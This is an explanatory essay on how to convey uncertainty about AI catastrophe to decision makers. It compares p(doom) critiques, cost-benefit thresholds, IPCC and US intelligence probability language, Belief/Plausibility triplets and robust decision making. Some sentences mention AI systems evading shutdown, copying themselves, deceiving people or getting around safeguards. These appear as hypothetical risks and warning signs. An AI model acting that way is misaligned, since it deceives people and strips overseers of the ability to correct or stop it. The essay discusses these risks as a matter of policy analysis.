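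Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike p(doom). In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky first objects that a useful probability of doom has to depend on what people do. He also complains that people with the same number may have entirely different ideas of how AI works, and that most have no training in expressing beliefs as probabilities. He compares p(doom) to an astrological sign that people use to show what sort of person they are.

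Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a licensing law and 4% with one, and that there is a 75% chance that legislators will pass the law. Her overall estimate is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20%, or 8%. If a minister hears 8%, finds it tolerable and drops the law, the risk rises to 20% by the forecaster's estimate. Another forecaster may also say 8% but think the law would make no difference. A minister who hears only the overall estimates can't tell which forecaster has given a strong reason to pass the law.

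Geoffrey Hinton said that if he were advising governments, he would tell them there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes this to introduce the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is unclear whether Hinton's figure assumes that governments take his advice. The institute's own claim is conditional. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, and says that sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent this.

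Officials can use probabilities of AI catastrophe to compare two specific policies, without having to imagine a world with no safety work. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay disagreed, concluding that probabilities were useless here because there is no baseline for AI risk without safety work. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect it, and climate scientists can project emissions if nobody tries to cut them, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of making them sell. The Delphi study came close to comparing policies in this way by collecting two sets of ratings, with and without "pragmatic" efforts.

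Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Commenters on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* pointed out that this question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and that every policy leaves some risk, so "prevent" still needs a number. One suggested asking what would reduce the risk from AI to about the background risk of nuclear war.

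Asking about policy at least reveals disagreements that a shared p(doom) would hide. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between two people who both take the danger seriously. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that mainly ask developers to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

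### When the exact figure matters

Some decisions depend on the probability much more than others. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the government does nothing, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a measure removes, B the measure's ordinary benefits and C its cost. The measure is worth taking if

p × r × L + B > C.

Suppose the loss is $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. All the figures in this table are invented.

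| Measure | Cost | Ordinary benefits | Share of risk removed | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks | $10 billion | $12 billion | 1% | 0% |
| Making developers report dangerous incidents | $0.5 billion | None | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halting AI development for years | $10 trillion | None | 50% | 20% |

Groups of forecasters and experts have given median estimates from about 0.1% to 25% for various versions of the catastrophe. The first two measures are worth taking at any probability in that range, so officials could adopt them without deciding which group to believe. But the halt would produce a net loss of $9.5 trillion if the probability is 1% and a net gain of $2.5 trillion if it is 25%.

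Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The cyberattack measure clearly meets this standard. The reporting rule meets it only if a "negligible" risk can still be higher than one in 2,000. The reader who asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restrictions would increase the risk also suggested checking that policies help if the risk is high. A government that takes only measures from the top of the table will do well if the risk is 1%, but if the risk is 25%, it will have rejected the measure that would have helped most.

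The other inputs can matter as much as p. If officials multiply L by ten to include the loss of future generations, the halt becomes worthwhile at 2%. If they treat extinction as infinitely bad, any measure that reduces the risk becomes worthwhile, however small p is and whatever the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. But if the halt removes only a tenth of the risk, it breaks even only when catastrophe is otherwise certain. And if a halt would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, it wouldn't be worthwhile at any value of p. Their disagreement with supporters of a halt is therefore partly about r, and a perfect estimate of p wouldn't resolve it.

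### The argument since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on what policies would achieve and less on the quality of forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, they compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is something like a separate species. They recommended that governments make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they also argued that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. Officials would still need some view of how likely AI is to be normal before they could weigh the harm from such measures against the protection they offer.

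The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, disputes much of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can keep advanced AI safe by controlling it without also aligning its goals. Yet *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025) reports that when Kapoor and others from the two camps compared their views, they found considerable agreement on what governments should do in the near future. People with very different forecasts can support measures like the first two in the table.

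In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out extraordinary interventions, but they want a stronger justification for them. They consider export controls on AI chips modest and pre-release testing of models fairly modest, since testing could give defenders time to prepare.

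Their main objection to keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is now practical. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best, so restrictions would delay access only briefly and would have to become harsher to keep working, which means r in the formula is small. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and looking for security flaws in hospitals' computers before attackers find them.

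Narayanan and Kapoor support their argument with history. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, but later dropped most of the restrictions. Encryption went on to make online banking possible. But the Knight Institute essay also mentions that governments expanded surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, and that nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable. Deciding which of these cases AI resembles means choosing a reference class, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasters applies here too.

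The 2026 essay is about people misusing AI, mostly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is instead about AI systems acting on their own. Screening DNA orders could also obstruct such a system, but the essay doesn't estimate how well resilience would work against one that was trying to get around it.

Resilience also requires governments to act early. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little to build it, and warn that if this continues, policymakers may be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, makes a related case for building the government's ability to oversee advanced AI. It assumes that transformative AI is a "real possibility" within ten years, and that its abilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain.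 It also assumes that a technology with such large effects on national security will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the capacity for oversight takes years to build. People can support the proposal whether they put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at 10% or 60%, though someone who put it at one in a million would have little reason to fund it.

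## How should uncertainty about AI risk be put to decision makers?

An official deciding whether to act now or wait needs to know how good the evidence behind a probability is and whether it will improve soon. A figure such as 5% doesn't show either on its own. Climate scientists and intelligence agencies faced this problem before AI researchers did and developed standard wording for it. Newer approaches involve dividing uncertainty into several parts or looking for policies that don't depend on a single probability.

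### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The IPCC distinguishes likelihood, which is the probability of an outcome, from confidence, which describes how sound the basis for a finding is. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how the panel's authors should assess each.

To choose a confidence level, a team of authors first rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both ratings to choose one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". These levels don't correspond to probabilities. For example, a physicist can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

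Authors should give a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high. Where scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, authors should report only the ratings for evidence and agreement, with an explanation. Human extinction caused by AI would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement", so a report that followed these rules would not give it a probability such as 5%. This would prevent false precision, but officials would lose the rough range of estimates, which is enough to choose some of the cheaper precautions.

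Other parts of the guidance would suit AI better. When a finding depends on a cause and its effect, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest assessing the two separately. A panel on AI could report high confidence that a system able to evade shutdown would be dangerous, and low confidence about when anyone will build one. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that report authors write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. Report authors also may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows.

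*Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, mentions complaints that authors had applied the IPCC's scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remained unclear. The panel still uses them. In *Background material* for an IPCC workshop, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) cite the 2010 guidance and explain that each report's authors make the confidence judgements. Two teams could therefore give the same evidence different confidence levels. An IPCC report also takes three to four years to produce, whereas the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts considerably in less than three months.

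### Probability words in US intelligence

American intelligence agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the agencies' web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts who express a probability in words must choose from set phrases, whose meanings differ from the IPCC's.

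| IPCC phrase | Probability | US intelligence phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

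An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. The intelligence scale also poorly suits estimates of extinction risk. The AI researchers' median of 5% lies on the boundary between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below the bottom of the scale. Analysts seldom need to distinguish a 0.4% chance from a 4% chance when they write about a foreign election, but the difference matters a great deal for human extinction.

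The directive's rules about reasoning would be more useful for AI. Analysts must state any assumption an argument depends on and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would change their judgement. They must also say how a judgement differs from the previous one. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids them from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

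Intelligence agencies have nevertheless struggled to agree on what confidence means. In an internal critique from 2019, the National Intelligence University (2024) found that all of them based confidence mainly on the quality of sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports, and senior officials complained that the confidence statements were confusing. The university considers it nonsensical, for example, to judge with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow.

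### Three things to report with a probability

It can make sense to call a conclusion very probable while expressing low confidence in it. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* describes an example. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure that it belonged to a weapons programme but could report this only with "low confidence", because the agency had found no other parts of the programme. General knowledge about Syria made the conclusion very probable, but there was little direct evidence. Bush decided not to attack because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat.

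Friedman and Zeckhauser propose replacing the single confidence level with three separate judgements. The last column of the table shows how they apply to estimates of extinction from AI.

| What to report | What it means | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | How far the estimate rests on evidence about this case instead of prior assumptions | Low |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How far apart well-informed people's estimates can be | Very wide |
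| Responsiveness to new information | How much further study could change the estimate in the time available | Probably low before 2030 |

The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why the last two matter. When President Obama was deciding whether to raid a compound in Pakistan, one CIA official put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and another put it at 60%. When Obama asked why, the second official explained that the agency's mistakes over Iraq had left him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had asked for more information in autumn 2010. By the following spring, the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it and the people in the compound might leave at any time, so Obama no longer had a good reason to wait, even though the evidence was still inconclusive.

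AI policy may present a similar choice. The sceptical and worried forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 expected that even a leading question, due to resolve by 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap between them. A United Nations scientific panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Both points weaken the case for waiting until experts agree, though narrower questions, such as how much AI speeds up research, may get answers sooner. Neither point proves that a particular measure is worth its cost.

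Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials can use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three fictional plans, each with a probability and brief statements about the three qualities. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that decision makers should gather more information first.

| What the analysts reported | Estimate could change with more study | Estimate unlikely to change |
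|---|---|---|
| Substantial disagreement | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Little disagreement | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants were least inclined to wait when analysts agreed and expected to learn little more, which is sensible. But disagreement made them want to wait even when the analysts had said that further study probably wouldn't help. Friedman and Zeckhauser don't regard this as a mistake, but it could cause harmful delays on AI. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that leaders may act with "exaggerated hesitancy" to avoid responsibility. Analysts who report wide disagreement in a briefing should therefore also say whether waiting is likely to reduce it.

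In a second experiment, 1,000 members of the public made political forecasts and rated each one on the three qualities. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed in consistent ways from question to question. Forecasters could probably supply the ratings without much training.

One objection from classical decision theory is that someone choosing a bet should care only about the probability, whether a 5% chance comes from a thousand records or from a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept this but answer that governments also have to justify the harm their policies cause, which requires evidence they can show to others. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about restrictions on AI. Responsiveness, meaning how much new information could change an estimate, matters even in the classical theory, for example when someone is deciding whether to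 pay to see a die's hidden faces.

### Belief, Plausibility and ignorance

Lohn would have officials ask experts for more than a probability. Each expert would also divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), written as [C, N, I]. Belief in catastrophe is C. Plausibility is C + I, which is everything except the evidence against catastrophe. For example, if a star on a die stands for catastrophe, and one star and two blanks are visible while three faces are hidden, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

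A courtroom example shows why ignorance needs its own number. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, which gives the jury 0.8 of Belief in his guilt. The remaining 0.2 is the chance that the testimony is worthless and the jury has learned nothing, so it isn't evidence of his innocence.

To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and divides C by C + N. An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] then both give a probability of 0.25. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely, with a Plausibility of 0.25. The second has almost no evidence either way, so Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. An official who hears "25%" from both can't tell that the second expert might change their mind completely after a little research.

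The same arithmetic could explain the 250-fold disagreement between sceptical and worried forecasters. If the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both groups have a Belief of 0.0005, but their probabilities are 0.001 and 0.25. They would disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe. Lohn doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the worried group also cited positive reasons for fear, but nobody asked the two groups the questions that would settle it.

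The conversion to a probability works badly when ignorance dominates. An expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999] has almost no evidence, yet the formula gives catastrophe a probability of 1. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give that expert a probability of about 0.5. It would also raise the second expert's probability from 0.25 to 0.499 but leave the first expert's at 0.25. Analysts should therefore leave such triplets unconverted.

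### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. If both treat the remainder as evidence against catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the matching parts gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The other two products, 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, add up to a conflict of 0.29.

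Two standard rules treat the conflict differently. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining values by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

Lohn repeats the exercise with other assumptions. In one version, the experts treat everything beyond their 15% and 20% as ignorance. In another, an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, so the analyst multiplies C and N by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance.

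| How the analyst treats the experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Remainder is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Each expert is 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

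Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into a Belief in catastrophe of 4.2%. The rule treats the experts as independent sources and each estimate as evidence against catastrophe, so together they count more strongly against it. Ten independent experts at 20% each would bring the figure down to about one in a million. That answer is absurd for AI experts, who mostly read the same research. For people who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging.

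Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that there are several rules for combining evidence and that they can give "strange and varied outcomes". In the best-known case, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting diagnoses, which makes a tumour certain.

Lohn also concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities, and that they have had less practice at it. The main aim is clearer communication, with accuracy second. But officials could easily misunderstand Plausibility. An expert who knows nothing has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and must call catastrophe 100% plausible. Lohn expects that large Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy. If officials took "99.7% plausible" to mean nearly certain, this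 would be another way of giving a number more authority than the evidence supports. Analysts should therefore always report Belief alongside Plausibility.

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, would object that officials still have to choose. In the earlier example, which used invented costs, a rule on reporting incidents was worth adopting if the chance of catastrophe was above 0.05%, and a long halt to AI development if it was above 20%. For the expert with a Belief of 0.001 (0.1%) and a Plausibility of 0.997 (99.7%), the reporting rule is worth adopting even on the lower figure. The halt is worth adopting only on the higher figure, so the official needs more than these two figures to decide on it.

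Bayesians can describe ignorance by spreading their confidence over many possible values of the chance. Two experts might both give 25% on average, one because they think the chance is almost certainly close to 25% and the other because they think it could be nearly anything. Lohn objects that this forces an analyst to assume a shape for the spread that the evidence seldom justifies. That is true, but choosing between Dempster's rule and Yager's is also an assumption, and in the example it changes Plausibility from 4% to 32%. The triplet seems better for describing evidence than for making the final choice. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of these methods, also praised them as a "rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

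### Policies that work across many models

Robust decision making starts with a set of policies, which analysts test in many models of the future that they can't rule out. They look for policies that give acceptable results in nearly all of the models, then examine where a promising policy fails and revise it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this approach with "predict-then-act", in which officials rank risks and prepare for the worst of them. Planners in American defence and Dutch flood control already use methods like robust decision making.

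Suppose advanced AI could arrive early or late, and could be dangerous or mild. The table gives invented losses in billions of dollars, including the cost of each policy.

| Policy | Early, dangerous | Early, mild | Late, dangerous | Late, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 5 | 60 | 0 |
| License all large models now | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Train inspectors now, license after a warning sign | 50 | 12 | 35 | 5 |

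Training inspectors is never the best policy, but it is at most $10 billion worse than the best. Doing nothing can be $60 billion worse, and immediate licensing can be $30 billion worse. Officials who would accept a shortfall of up to $15 billion can therefore choose to train inspectors without agreeing on any probabilities.

The table also shows that the combined probability of the dangerous futures is the one worth debating. Doing nothing can have the lowest average loss only if that probability is below 22%, and immediate licensing only if it is above 64%. Anyone whose estimate is between those figures should choose the inspectors, whatever they believe about the arrival date.

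As with a scenario grid, the results depend on which futures the analysts include, and someone must also decide what counts as acceptable. The work also takes time, and Mengesha and colleagues say that a shortage of working hours limited the size of their pilot. A policy that takes effect after a warning sign needs a sign that people can recognise. AI companies have published warning thresholds for their own models, but these differ considerably, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

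### Auditing a model

Officials will still receive forecasts from models, and an auditor can test these with sensitivity analysis, which in its simplest form changes one input at a time. For example, the AI Futures Project's simple calculation from August 2026 put the full automation of coding in May 2028. If the speed engineers gain from AI doubles every ten months instead of every five, the date moves to early 2030.

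Changing inputs one at a time can make a forecast look too stable, because several inputs may be wrong at once. With a ten-month doubling time, a present speed-up of 1.2-fold instead of 2-fold, and a required speed-up of 32-fold instead of 20-fold, the forecast date is autumn 2032. An auditor should therefore also vary inputs together and report which combinations would change the decision. For example, a forecast date two years later may not matter to a ministry whose training programme takes ten years.

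Varying a model's inputs can't reveal a mistake in its structure, such as a missing obstacle or a growth curve of the wrong shape. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate this kind of uncertainty. Comparing the model with independently built ones may help.

Auditors also need a record of the assumptions. An entry for Bio Anchors could have read: "Algorithms improve by about 30% a year. This estimate comes mostly from one study of image recognition and was lowered by judgement. If the true rate is 200%, the date moves from 2050 to about 2036." The dates in this example come from the simplified version of the model. Attaching a short record like this to the final chart would take almost no effort.

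Touzet and colleagues outline one possible system, in which developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits on acceptable risk that they set in advance. The proposal leaves the choice of limits to policymakers. Auditors would need access to the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

### How an international report handles disagreement

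Over 100 experts contributed to the latest International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) explains that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The IPCC gives governments more power. According to Skea and colleagues, its 195 member governments negotiate each report's summary line by line. This makes it harder for them to disown the wording later, but it also lets them bargain over how the summary describes uncertainty.

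The second International AI Safety Report calls AI's overall course "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The report uses scenarios and forecasts to describe possible outcomes and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Experts who disagree can accept the same scenarios because none of them has to endorse a single forecast. But an official who hears only the scenarios can't tell why some experts consider one more likely than another.

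Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, has also expressed uncertainty without a number. Xinhua quotes him as saying that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. In Lohn's terms, this is a claim about Plausibility, because it concerns the weakness of the evidence against catastrophe. Bengio also mentioned growing evidence that AI systems deceive people, which belongs under Belief because it is evidence of danger. Officials would understand his position better if he told them how strong he thinks the evidence is on each side.

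### Rewriting "experts put the risk at 5%"

The methods give officials different information, and some are much cheaper than others.

| Method | What an official learns | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | The odds for a single bet | Cheap, but hides the quality of the evidence |
| IPCC scales | How probable a finding is and how well founded | Slow, and may give no probability for AI catastrophe |
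| US intelligence standard | Rough odds, key assumptions and signs to watch for | Too coarse for small probabilities |
| Friedman and Zeckhauser's three judgements | Whether the estimate has good support, is disputed or could soon change | Three more judgements, with no standard scale |
| Belief and Plausibility | Whether a low figure reflects evidence of safety or a lack of evidence | Unfamiliar, and depends on the combining rule |
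| Robust decision making | Which policies work without an agreed probability | Many scenarios and a lot of staff time |
| Sensitivity analysis | Which inputs could change the decision | Requires access to the model and misses structural errors |

In a short briefing, the additions most worth the effort are probably a numerical range, Friedman and Zeckhauser's three judgements, and a statement of assumptions and signs to watch for, as intelligence agencies routinely provide. Together they take only a few sentences. Robust decision making is worth the effort when a measure is expensive and experts are unlikely to agree in time.

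The first step in rewriting the claim is to find out which 5% it refers to. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, three of the four questions about extinction or extremely bad outcomes had that median. Suppose it was the general question about extinction or disempowerment. A speaker with time for one sentence could say that the median AI researcher who answered gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minister's briefing could say more:

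In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. When the question was about losing control of AI, the median was 10%. The team invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and roughly 15% took part. Those who declined may hold different views. The question had no time limit and did not specify what governments or companies would do to reduce the danger. The 5% summarises opinions and cannot be checked against past cases. Well-informed people disagree widely, and group medians in other studies, which asked somewhat different questions, ranged from about 0.1% to 25%. More research is unlikely to settle the matter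 before 2030. Proof that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down would be a reason to raise the estimate, and reliable ways of keeping highly capable systems under control would be a reason to lower it.
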